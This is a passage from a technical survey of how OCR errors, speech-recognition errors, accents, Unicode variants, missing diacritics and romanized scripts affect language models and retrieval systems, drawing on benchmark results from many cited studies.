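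The adapter experiment provides even less evidence about noise in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. An adapter makes a limited correction to a model that has already been trained, whereas in pretraining the same misspelling can appear in many different sentences while the model is still learning what words mean. The strong results of large translation models suggest that models learn some robustness to misspellings from ordinary training data, as does the earlier comparison in which Llama 3.1 handled noise better than a similar model trained on much less text. But those models differ in more than the number of misspellings in their training data.

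Research on noisy pretraining data often measures how much the noise interferes with learning. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) deliberately corrupts the training text of models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, then measures how well they predict clean text. This does not show whether misspellings in pretraining teach a model to read typos. To test that, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one on the original text and one on the same text with its misspellings corrected, and compare them on noisy input.

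## Errors from scanned and digitized documents

Most of the noise in the translation tests came from people typing or imitated it. OCR errors depend instead on letter shapes, the condition of the page and its layout. OCR software confuses "rn" with "m" and the letter O with zero, and it splits or joins words when the gaps between letters are uneven.

Old printing causes additional errors. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample from an eighteenth-century text that has "pi&ure" for "picture", probably because printers joined "c" and "t" in a shape that resembles an ampersand. The same sentence has "gneralfcope" for "general scope". The software dropped a letter and a space, and it read the long s, an old form of "s", as an "f".

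The software also has to work out the order of the text. If it reads straight across a two-column page, every word can be correct while the sentences make no sense. In a damaged table, a number can end up under the wrong heading. Typing rarely causes such errors, and a spell-checker can't find them.

van Strien, Beelen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, show part of a letter in an Australian newspaper.

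| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct | To the Editor of the Herald. |
| OCR | ’ Io the Editor of the Berala. |

The correct line has 28 characters. The OCR version has three wrong letters ("I" for "T", "B" for "H" and "a" for "d") and two extra characters at the start, a stray mark and a space. The character error rate is therefore (3 + 2)/28, or about 18%. Counting the mark as an extra word, the word error rate is 3/6, or 50%. Two lines later, the name of the governor, M. de Saisset, appears as "Siisseî", so a historian who searches for "Saisset" won't find that line.

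### Effects on search, names and topics

van Strien and colleagues ran common language tools on both the OCR text and the human-corrected text of newspaper articles, from a collection of 30,509. They treated the results on the corrected text as the right answers, and grouped the articles by the share of characters that differed, which is close to the character error rate. In the table, the first row is calculated from a ratio they report, and the scores for names and grammar run from 0 to 1.

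| Result on OCR text | Under 10% wrong | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer articles found by search | 15% | 26% | 41% | 57% |
| Names of people | 0.87 | – | – | 0.63 |
| Names of places | 0.76 | – | – | 0.54 |
| Grammatical links, neighbouring words | 0.82 | – | – | 0.57 |
| Grammatical links, over five words apart | 0.57 | – | – | 0.09 |
| Articles put in the matching topic | 42% | – | – | 20% |

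Some tasks begin to fail well below an error rate of 10%. One is splitting text into sentences, because a single wrong character can cut a sentence in two. Links between distant words are unreliable even in the group of texts with the fewest errors. Search worsens more steadily, with no obvious threshold. For topic analysis, which sorts articles by the words they share, van Strien and colleagues recommend an error rate below 10%, or at worst below 20%. They also cite a 2019 study by Hill and Hengchen, in which most tasks went badly once more than 20% to 30% of the text was wrong.

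The scores for names and grammar probably understate the damage because they cover only words that a program could match to the corrected text, which was 78% of the words in the best group and 30% in the worst. Scores for place names start lower than those for people's names but fall by almost the same amount, although the researchers conclude that errors affect place names more.

The evidence on topic analysis is mixed. KB Lab, part of the Dutch national library, found that OCR errors in Dutch newspapers, journals and books did not generally harm topic analysis or document classification, and that results on OCR text were sometimes better. Van Strien and colleagues measured whether OCR text produced the same topics as corrected text. Topic analysis can give different topics each time it runs, and they don't report how well two runs on the same corrected text would agree, so their 42% figure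 is hard to interpret.

### Wrong characters and wrong layout in question answering

Many systems answer questions about documents by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds the passages that best match the question and a language model writes an answer from them. An OCR error can make the search miss the right passage or cause the model to answer incorrectly. Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, asked a RAG system which Visigothic king Witeric had deposed. It answered "Liuva 11" because the OCR software had read the Roman numeral in "Liuva II" as an eleven.

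*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces OHRBench, a benchmark of 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages of textbooks, newspapers, legal documents and other material. On a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems averaged 36.1 with human-checked text and 31.1 with text from the best OCR tool, a relative drop of 14%. Scores with two other tools, Marker and GOT, were 29.5 and 24.6, even though their output had nearly the same edit distance from the correct text.

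Zhang and colleagues then tested two kinds of noise separately. "Semantic noise" consisted of recognition errors from running OCR on deliberately degraded pages, and at its worst it cut performance by nearly half. "Formatting noise" barely affected questions about plain text, but on questions about tables, formulas and charts it lowered retrieval performance by up to 12.7% and answering performance by up to 9.1%.

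Formatting noise here means things like surplus commands for bold type, or a table written in a different notation, which leave the content in place. These results therefore don't show that wrong characters matter far more than layout errors of every kind, such as lost reading order. On questions that required joining separated paragraphs, the best tool overall, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored only 8.8, while MinerU, which uses rules to order the text, scored 17.8. Even perfect text scored only 18.7.

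A later benchmark, *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026), tests layout more directly by running ten OCR tools on 570 difficult business documents. The table shows averages for some of the eleven document types.

| Document type | OCR accuracy, % | Answer accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Several fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Strikethrough, colour or bold that affects the meaning | 82.9 | 52.8 |
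| Historical books | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| Tables that continue across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Very wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |

Watermarks and meaningful formatting lower OCR accuracy by similar amounts but affect a language model's answers very differently. A watermark garbles scattered characters, and the model can often work out the words from context. When OCR drops formatting, the remaining text may hold no clues to the original meaning. In one contract, "ninety (90)" days had been struck out and replaced with "sixty (60)", and $5,000 with $2,000. The OCR text kept every character but lost the strikethrough lines, giving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the language model attributed the contradiction to drafting errors.

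With one of the tools, PaddleOCR-VL, losing the formatting lowered retrieval by 10.6 points and answer accuracy by 41.2, so the system often found the right passage but still answered incorrectly. On very wide or long pages, both fell by 20 to 22 points, which suggests retrieval was the main problem. The answer percentages may be relative to the score on perfect text, because Sun and colleagues report that score as 100% in this comparison and 89.8% in another.

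### When language models repair OCR text, and when they damage it

Libraries hold millions of pages that they digitized years ago with weaker software. Reprocessing them would be expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to correct errors in the old text, usually without the page image.

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about whether language models can correct errors in digitized text. In *CLOCR-C*, Bourne (2024) found that the best model reduced the character error rate of a collection of newspapers and periodicals by over 60%. Boros and colleagues, as summarized by Kanerva and colleagues, found that models including GPT-4 often made historical transcripts worse.

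Kanerva and colleagues got both outcomes in one experiment with eighteenth-century English texts and Finnish newspapers from 1836 to 1918. The table shows how much each model reduced the character error rate. A negative figure means the model added errors.

| Model | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.7% | −47.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.6% | −19.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −14.9% | −76.5% |

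One likely reason for the difference is how well each model knows the language, since none of the open models officially supports Finnish. The results also depend on the scoring method, so two studies could report different results for the same output. Llama tended to add an introduction and a list of its corrections, and leaving that text in changed its English result from a 38.7% improvement to a 53.6% deterioration. The scoring also ignored certain differences between old and modern spelling, such as the long s. If those had counted as errors, GPT-4o's improvement in English would have been 34.9%, and it would have made the Finnish text 10.1% worse.

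Newer models still differ in how well they correct OCR text. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max improved text from historical newspapers most consistently, and the best combination of OCR and correction had a character error rate of 1.53%. The smaller Qwen3 32B raised the error rate of one OCR engine's text from 3.66% to 4.80%, mainly by adding text.

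*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of methods. It describes a contest in which systems corrected English, French and German newspapers and books from the seventeenth to the twentieth century. The last column is the share of passages that a system improved minus the share it made worse.

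| System | Method | Error rate | Improved minus worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 2.26% | 0 |
| L3i | Qwen3-14B trained on the contest data | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| BLOCR | DeepSeek or Gemma 3 with instructions only | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| BnF-Mistral | Mistral model trained on old documents and the contest data | 0.50% | 0.90 |

Training on examples of corrections isn't enough on its own, since L3i did worse than a system that only received instructions. BnF-Mistral had also trained on about 80 billion tokens of text from before 1900, which probably made it less likely to treat old spellings as mistakes. An automatic check flagged suspicious corrections and made the model try again, up to three times, which reduced the share of flagged corrections from 42% to 6%. The contest didn't test these features separately, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

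Correction also helps more when the text is noisier. On the noisiest set of German book pages, the best system cut the error rate from 5.46% to 0.82%. On nearly clean pages, the rate fell only from 0.40% to 0.29%, because there was little to fix and any unnecessary change added an error. A fourth system, from the team Zakaria-ENSIAS, improved far more French passages than it damaged but still raised the overall error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%, so a few bad failures must have outweighed many small repairs.

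The contest ignored capitals and punctuation and did not require old letter forms, which suits people who want to search an archive, but a historian may need the exact wording. Ehrmann and colleagues warn that a model that silently modernizes the vocabulary alters the source, even if the result is fluent. Gómez Rey and colleagues found that correction by language models did not consistently improve the text of Spanish academic publications about the Visigoths, and often made accurate text worse.

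A correction method that works in one language may not work in another. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found that correction without the image significantly improved the output of four of seven OCR systems for Ancient Greek but worsened that of six of seven for Arabic. The Greek texts were whole pages and the Arabic ones single lines, so a lack of context may have contributed to the worse results in Arabic.

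### Models that read the page and guess

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can transcribe a page directly. It can use context to read a faint word, but it can also write a plausible word that isn't on the page. Readers can tell that a garbled word like "Berala" is an error, but they have no sign of one when the model replaces a surname with another real surname.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 poorly preserved pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship. People use these pages to investigate human rights abuses. The table compares the system with the lowest median error rate to two traditional systems.

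| System | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| DocTR (traditional) | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen did much better than DocTR on a typical page, but its mean was slightly worse because it failed badly on some pages. This qualifies the paper's conclusion that vision-language models consistently had lower error rates, although Qwen made fewer word errors than DocTR both on a typical page and on average.

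The more worrying errors barely affect these rates. Gardella and colleagues found models that added people to lists of names or replaced one person or country with another, usually where the page was clearly legible. Where it was unreadable, most models made up words instead of marking the place as instructed. They also corrected the original spelling inconsistently. Qwen, for example, fixed "avejas" but left "permamentes". The paper gives examples of these errors but no counts.

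*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured silent correction using clear page images with deliberate misspellings, such as "prbolem", which an accurate system should copy. In the most affected model, olmOCR, 58.6% of the errors on scrambled English words were corrections to the proper spelling. olmOCR got only 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong, so it silently corrected about 2.8% of them. The paper describes the 58.6% as a share of all the scrambled words, but its other results show that it is a share of the errors.

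The misspellings also made models misread other words on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. Gemini 3 Flash corrected none of the scrambled words and was about as stable as Tesseract and DocTR, so a language model can read text without rewriting it. In a separate test on single highlighted words, Qwen3-VL-4B corrected up to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters but none with eight or more.

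Karamolegkou and colleagues found larger effects in Greek and Arabic. When they changed the order of characters in the printed text, error rates rose by 11 to 42 points for vision-language models and by 3 to 6 for traditional systems. Only the vision-language models got stuck repeating text or put Latin letters into Arabic lines. Still, they were often more accurate on real scans than Tesseract, which had not been trained on such books. Kraken, a traditional system that had been trained on them, was the most accurate in Arabic and tied for the lowest character error rate in Greek.

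Recent page readers can also omit text without leaving a visible gap. In an example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), Logics-Parsing-v2 processed a clean page of company ratings for environmental, social and governance performance. It omitted the "Social" label and its 25% weight, but kept the labels on either side and all three scores.

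## Speech recognition errors and dictated input

A spoken question usually passes through at least two programs before the speaker gets an answer. A speech recognizer turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model processes the transcript as if someone had typed it. Some dictation tools add a program between the two that tidies the transcript. Researchers call this a cascade.

A spoken question can change at every stage before it reaches the language model. Speakers add fillers, abandon sentences and correct themselves. The recognizer may write "the break" for "tea break", an example from *Beyond WER* (2026). It can also garble names and numbers, skip words or insert ones that nobody said, and it has to infer punctuation because people rarely say it aloud. In *Lost in Transcription* (Havare, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), the programming function "realloc()" became "real lock open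 close parentheses". Tidying the transcript can then remove or rearrange facts. The language model receives only the final text, so it can't check a doubtful word against the recording.

### What word error rate leaves out

Suppose someone asks aloud which café near the museum is open tomorrow morning, and two recognizers each get one of the nine words wrong.

| Transcript | Word error rate | Character error rate |
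|---|---|---|
| which café near a museum is open tomorrow morning | 11% | 6% |
| which café near the mausoleum is open tomorrow morning | 11% | 6% |

The rates are the same, but only the first transcript is likely to lead to the right café. The second is also hard to correct because it is a sensible question about a different place.

*Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) therefore uses an entity error rate, the share of names and other key terms with any transcription error. If "museum" is the only key term here, the rate is 0% for the first transcript and 100% for the second.

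*MEDSAGE* (Binici, Kashyap and colleagues, 2024) provides a real example, using recordings of 57 staged consultations between doctors and patients. Three speech recognizers transcribed the recordings, and Llama 3 8B summarized each transcript. The last column shows how well the medical terms in these summaries matched those in reference summaries, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the transcript | Word error rate | Medical terms |
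|---|---|---|
| Human transcriber | – | 22.1 |
| Whisper-large | 25% | 21.4 |
| Whisper-tiny | 44% | 19.9 |
| Wav2vec2-base | 45% | 17.0 |

Whisper-large got a quarter of the words wrong but barely affected the summary scores. The other two recognizers, Whisper-tiny and Wav2vec2-base, had nearly the same error rate, yet Wav2vec2-base lowered the scores by more than twice as many points as Whisper-tiny. The smaller differences are uncertain because the scores are low even with human transcripts and the test used only 57 conversations.

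### Questions reworded as speech

Hu and colleagues studied the effect of spoken wording without recognition errors by having a language model rewrite written questions as people might say them. The table shows the relative change in accuracy over all six benchmarks, calculated the same way as in their typing-error tests.

| Version of the question | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Conversational, then compressed by a tidying model | −24.1% |
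| Conversational, with fillers deleted | −7.6% |
| Conversational | −7.4% |
| Conversational, then tightened in the same order | −7.0% |
| Prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Written, without capitals or punctuation | −2.7% |
| Written, with numbers as words | −2.0% |
| Written, with up to three sound-alike words | −0.4% |

Deleting the fillers from the conversational version did not recover any accuracy, although adding fillers to a written question does lower it. The structure of the conversational version must therefore cause much of the loss. It averaged 69 words instead of 41 and tended to string the facts together in one long sentence.

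Hu and colleagues examined 20 maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in written form but not in conversational form. In 11 cases, the model attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. In one problem, two DVDs had been played 356 and 135 times, and each could be played 1,000 times before it broke. The model correctly worked out from the written version that 1,509 plays remained, but when given the conversational version, it treated 1,000 as the limit for both discs together and answered 509. In five other cases, it worked out the intermediate steps but answered the wrong final question. None of the failures was an arithmetic error. Converting the problems to conversational form had changed the meaning of three of them, so those weren't fair tests.

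The small loss from sound-alike words is weak evidence that recognition errors are harmless, because the program swapped at most three words per question, such as "weak" for "week". It also left number words unchanged and didn't garble names the way recognizers do.

Speech-based input lowered scores more than typing errors did only on tasks where the model had to construct an answer. On arithmetic and programming, the six speech-based versions lowered scores by an average of 6 to 7 points more than the six kinds of typing error. The two multiple-choice benchmarks showed no measurable difference. Without the compressed version, the gap on arithmetic would shrink by about half, to 3 to 4 points. The size of the gap also depends on how many typos the researchers inserted. Letting the model reason before answering recovered most of the points lost to wrong letters but few of those lost to spoken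 wording.

### Errors from real recognizers

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, used a synthetic voice to read 1,500 Korean questions aloud and mixed in background noise. OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the audio, and four language models answered the transcribed questions from a passage of correct text. The table shows how closely two of these models' answers matched the right ones, from 0 to 1. The last column is for a model that took the audio directly.

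| Question | Character error rate | Qwen2.5-7B | EXAONE-3.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (audio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 0.819 | 0.870 | – |
| Speech without noise | 3.2% | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.850 |
| Noise as loud as the voice | 11.4% | 0.761 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| Noise 10 decibels louder | 49.8% | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.630 |

When the recognizer made few errors, they did little harm. In the loudest noise, all four language models kept between 63% and 71% of their score on correct text, although those scores differed widely. Jung and Choi conclude that a stronger language model can do little about information the recognizer has already lost.

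A single wrong character could change the question. In one example, the recognizer turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first" dynasty. Across 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.647. This is well below its score on correct text, but Jung and Choi don't report its score on correct transcripts of the same questions, so some of these questions may have been harder.

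Havare and colleagues also used a synthetic voice to test spoken questions about computer code. For English questions, a search program returned the right piece of code in its top five results 92% of the time when given the original text and 87% of the time when given Whisper's transcript. Such tests may be too easy because a synthetic voice mispronounces nothing. Hu and colleagues decided not to report results from synthetic audio because they expected a recognizer to transcribe it almost perfectly.

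### Hesitations, repetitions and changes of mind

Some systems have more trouble understanding people who hesitate or stutter. For *VocalBench-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) edited 2,300 factual questions to include such disfluencies, then had a speech synthesizer read them. They tested 22 models that take audio directly and a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o. The table shows how much of its accuracy on fluent speech each system kept.

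| Speech | Whisper and GPT-4o | GPT-4o-audio | Average of 22 audio models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers | 96% | 99% | 89% |
| Repeated words and sounds | 83% | 94% | 76% |
| One question, then a correction to another | 99% | 95% | 74% |
| Irrelevant talk, then "let's start over" and the question | 99% | 99% | 48% |
| White noise | 94% | 20% | 88% |
| Average of all nine conditions | 95% | 89% | 82% |

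Repeating whole words did little harm, but repeating sounds inside words, which resembles stuttering, lowered the audio models' accuracy by about a third. The average for "let's start over" was low, but some models kept about 90% or more of their accuracy. Others kept less than 30%, often because they responded to the irrelevant opening.

Liu, Hou and colleagues also report a human score of 97%, but it isn't comparable because the human raters judged whether the meaning was clear instead of answering the questions.

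A test with real speech produced a very different result for corrections. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 people making 100 requests to a voice assistant. Some requests included a correction, such as changing a flight's destination from New York to Boston. On these requests, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, which takes audio directly, completed 59% of the tasks, while a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o completed 18%. These percentages correspond to 10 and 3 successes out of 17, although the paper lists 21 such requests. Fillers made little difference to either system.

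The cascade had kept 99% of its accuracy on corrected questions in the synthetic test. The recorded requests were harder because the assistant had to choose the right tool and fill in every detail. The assistant could also respond too soon, and the cascade interrupted the speaker in about a third of cases. GPT-Realtime and GPT-4o are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hearing the audio.

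### Accents and groups of speakers

Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five commercial speech recognition systems had nearly twice the word error rate for African American speakers as for white speakers. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) cites this finding and tests whether differences in recognition affect a language model's answers. Four synthetic voices with different English accents read questions that require facts from more than one document. Whisper transcribed the questions, and a language model answered them with the help of a search. The table shows results for 1,000 questions with the simplest search method.

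| Voice | Word error rate | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct text) | – | 0.617 |
| American | 9.4% | 0.574 |
| Filipino | 10.6% | 0.561 |
| Indian | 11.0% | 0.558 |
| Nigerian | 14.5% | 0.513 |

Answers got worse as the error rate rose, with a correlation of 0.88 across three question sets and four search methods. This is consistent with the museum example, because an average over 1,000 questions from one recognizer hides differences in which words were wrong. Those differences mattered a great deal for individual questions. In this set, a misrecognized name was involved in 67% to 82% of the cases where speech turned a right answer into a wrong one.

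Bao used one voice for each accent, so some of the difference could come from the voice rather than the accent. The error rates may also be too high, because the paper mentions ignoring capitals but not punctuation, so a missing comma could count as a wrong word.

The gap also appears in commercial assistants that take audio directly. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested such assistants on calls from simulated customers about returns and exchanges. Replacing American voices with a range of accents lowered the share of completed tasks from 48% to 30% for xAI's assistant and from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, but only from 45% to 44% for Google's. Many calls failed at the identity check because the assistant misheard a name or email address, even after the customer had spelled it out. Small differences are uncertain, as adding interruptions to the calls seemed to improve xAI's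 result by 4 points.

In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's newer gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones, so the share of wrong answers nearly doubled. By contrast, *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that two audio models transcribed six accents about equally well, with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%.

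Most of these tests of what happens after recognition use synthetic accents, which may differ from how people speak. They show that gaps in recognition accuracy can affect the model's answer, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect for real speakers.

### Repairing the transcript

A recognizer can produce several candidate transcripts, and one may contain a word that the first choice missed. Bao searched with up to five candidates per question and gave the combined results to the language model. This closed only a small part of the gap between speech and correct text. Replacing names with similar-sounding ones from the documents also closed only a small part. When a name is outside the recognizer's vocabulary, all five candidates may get it wrong.

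*RECOVER* (2026) had GPT-4o choose among candidate transcripts instead. The share of names and key terms transcribed correctly rose by 0.5 to 14.1 percentage points across five collections of recordings. The smallest gain was on a collection where Whisper already got 96.4% of them right. Merging the candidates raised the word error rate on very noisy recordings from 35.8% to at least 40%.

Language models correct speech recognition errors best when the text makes the error obvious. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), models readily changed "fexifenadine" to "fexofenadine", an allergy drug, but struggled when the recognizer had replaced "metformin" with "warfarin". Both are real drugs, and the sentence may make sense with either. Correction helped the weaker recognizers substantially but did little for the strongest ones, and sometimes made their transcripts worse.

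Other results are mixed too. When GPT-4o-mini corrected the transcripts, Havare and colleagues' search found the right code 90% of the time, recovering three of the five points it had lost. In Binici and colleagues' first test, correction made the medical summaries worse in five of six combinations of recognizer and summarizing model. *Large Language Models based ASR Error Correction for Child Conversations* (2025) found that giving the corrector earlier parts of the conversation increased the error rate, probably because those parts contained recognition errors too.

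Warning the model that its input came from a speech recognizer doesn't reliably help. When Jung and Choi added such a warning and asked the models to infer what the speaker meant, the two largest models' scores barely changed and SOLAR-10.7B's fell from 0.606 to 0.569.

Training on simulated errors was more successful. Binici and colleagues had language models insert errors such as "tie-and-all" for "Tylenol" into clean dialogues, at rates matching those of real speech recognizers. Training Mistral 7B on a mixture of clean and altered dialogues raised its score on medical terms from 20.8 to 24.2, while training on clean dialogues alone lowered it to 16.8. The 24.2 came from the best of three amounts of altered text, and with Gemma 7B one of the three amounts slightly lowered the score.

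### Models that take audio directly

A model that takes audio directly doesn't need a transcript, so in principle it can use information that a cascade loses in transcription. In Jung and Choi's test, the audio model beat the cascade built on a similar 7-billion-parameter language model at every noise level. However, the audio model scored 0.850 on speech without noise, while the cascade's language model scored 0.819 on perfect text. Avoiding transcription errors can't explain that gap, so the audio model was probably better at the task itself. Its lead over the cascade also grew from 0.037 to 0.112 in loud noise, which suggests that direct audio helped too.

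Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared audio models with cascades that used the same language models and reached a less favourable conclusion. In most uses, the audio models behaved like cascades. The words of the transcript appeared in their hidden states, and erasing this text-like information showed that the models needed it. When noise was as loud as the voice, the audio models did up to 7.6% worse than the cascades, even where they had been ahead on clean speech.

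*PARSA-Bench* (2026) also suggests that audio models still depend on recognizing the words. On Persian tasks such as translation and reading comprehension, a correct transcript improved their results substantially, especially for recordings they had transcribed badly themselves.

Audio models seem to vary in how well they tolerate noise, since GPT-4o-audio lost 80% of its accuracy in white noise while most others lost little. Accents may be a more persistent problem. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) found that how well a speech translation system handles accents depends mainly on its speech encoder, the part that processes the sound. Audio models also have speech encoders, and several of the models that Liu, Hou and colleagues tested use Whisper's.

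## Accents, Unicode variants and transliteration

Text that looks identical on screen can reach a language model as different bytes. Unicode can represent "é" as a single code point, which UTF-8 stores as the bytes C3 A9 in hexadecimal. It can also represent it as an ordinary "e" followed by a combining accent, and UTF-8 stores this pair as 65 CC 81. A tokenizer may split "café" differently depending on which version it receives, even though the user has made no mistake.

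### Unicode normalization

Unicode defines several normalization forms, which are rules for converting such variants into one version. NFC joins a letter and its accent into one code point where one exists, and NFD splits them apart. NFKC does what NFC does and also replaces special versions of characters with plain ones.

| Text | NFC | NFD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| é as one code point | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 |
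| e plus combining accent | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 |
| Full-width Ｐ | Ｐ | Ｐ | P |
| 10² | 10² | 10² | 102 |
| Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а |

Any of the three normalization forms makes the two versions of "é" identical. NFKC can also lose meaning, since it turns 10² (a hundred) into 102, and nothing in the output shows which the writer meant. None of the forms changes a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a" it resembles, because they are different letters.

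Of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, ten apply no Unicode normalization, so their vocabularies can contain two tokens that both look like "é". Qwen 3's and Aya's tokenizers apply NFC, TokenMonster applies NFD, and the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, applies NFKC.

NFKC made a large difference when English questions were written in decorative characters, such as circled or double-struck letters. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, which applies NFKC, lost 9% of its accuracy, while the other 13 models lost 58% to 67%. However, a model with that tokenizer can't reproduce such characters.

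Replacing English letters with look-alikes from other alphabets lowered accuracy by 11% on average. Invisible "zero-width" characters can get into text when people copy it between programs. They made almost no difference in Chinese but lowered accuracy by 24% in Farsi, probably because Farsi writers use some of them to control how letters join.

### When missing marks change the word

Diacritics are marks added to letters, such as accents, tone marks, dots and strokes. Vietnamese uses them for tones and vowels. *A Survey on Vietnamese Document Analysis and Recognition* (2025) gives the example of "ma" (ghost), "má" (mother) and "mà" (but). Someone without a Vietnamese keyboard may type "ma" for all three.

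Yoruba, a Nigerian language, also marks tone. *Yo-ByT5* (2026) lists four readings of the unmarked word "igba", including "two hundred", "time" (*ìgbà*) and "calabash" (*igbá*). In a collection of about a million words of Yoruba text, 85% of the words carry marks. Without them, 32% of the distinct word forms could stand for more than one word.

The Arabic word علم can mean "knowledge", "flag" or "he taught", depending on its short vowels. Arabic writers normally leave out the marks for these vowels, except in children's books and religious texts. *Proper Noun Diacritization for Arabic Wikipedia* (2025) found no marks in 99.45% of the entries in its dataset. An Arabic message without vowel marks is therefore standard text, whereas a Vietnamese message without diacritics is missing information that the writer would normally include.

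In *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026), removing diacritics did more damage than any other change to the text. It turned 11.7%, 23.3% and 28.0% of predictions from right to wrong in three classification models. The net loss in accuracy was presumably smaller, because some other predictions would have gone from wrong to right. A fourth model, GLiNER, changed relatively few answers, partly because it often gave nearly every text the same label.

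Altıntaş and colleagues simulated typing Turkish and Italian on an English keyboard, which turns the Turkish "ş" into "s", for example. Accuracy fell moderately, by 16% in Turkish and 18% in Italian. Using the wrong accent in Italian, such as "é" for "è", lowered accuracy by 10%.

Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2020), in *The Challenge of Diacritics in Yorùbá Embeddings*, trained word vectors on the same Yoruba Wikipedia text with and without diacritics, and the vectors trained without them did better on average. Removing diacritics merges several rare spellings into one common spelling, which may help when training text is scarce. The tests compared words in isolation, so they don't show whether a model could tell apart the meanings of an unmarked word such as "igba" in a sentence.

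Adding correct diacritics can do more harm than removing them if a model has rarely seen text with those marks. Farsi uses the Arabic script and usually omits short vowels. When Altıntaş and colleagues added the optional vowel marks to Farsi questions, accuracy fell by 41% on average, although the marks make the words less ambiguous.

*When Similar Means Different* (2026) tested models on Arabic and Hebrew words that resemble each other. Adding vowel marks lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.8 points when it had to identify related words and by 45.9 points when it had to tell meanings apart. DeepSeek-v4-pro lost 9.4 points on the second task. Unfamiliar spelling alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's larger drop, since it identified related words almost as accurately with the marks as without them.

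### Putting the marks back

A program can restore missing marks before a model reads the text, but it has to choose between the possible readings. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* (2025) compares models with the simplest baseline, a hypothetical model called "Echo" that returns its input unchanged. Most letters in Romanian text have no marks, so Echo gets most characters right. But when the correct word is "fața" (the face), Echo returns "fata" (the girl), which is the wrong word even though three of its four letters are right.

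Restoration is also difficult when a dialect differs from the formal language. *SHAMS* (2026) tested it on Levantine Arabic, the everyday Arabic of countries such as Lebanon and Syria. By the strictest measure, the systems Catt, Shakkala and Mishkal had error rates of 26.8% to 28.8%. Many of their errors were in the grammatical endings of formal Arabic, which Levantine speakers don't pronounce.

### Languages typed in Latin letters

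Many people type Hindi, Arabic and other languages in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives the Hindi example "aap kaise hain" (how are you?). Arabic writers often use digits for sounds that have no Latin letter, such as "3" for ع.

Romanized Hindi has no fixed spelling. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a message sent to an Indian maternal health organization: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". The writer asks what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. The message leaves out vowels that another writer would include, and "ky" appears to be a second spelling of "kya" (what).

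In Khullar and colleagues' sample of WhatsApp messages, Latin letters were more common than the native script for some languages. Senders used Latin letters for 702 of the 860 Hindi messages and 383 of the 523 Telugu messages, but for fewer than half of the messages in Kannada, Marathi and Nepali.

The models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to judge. The table shows weighted F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. GPT-4o did all the rewriting.

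| What the model received | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Messages in Latin letters | 75.9 | 70.5 |
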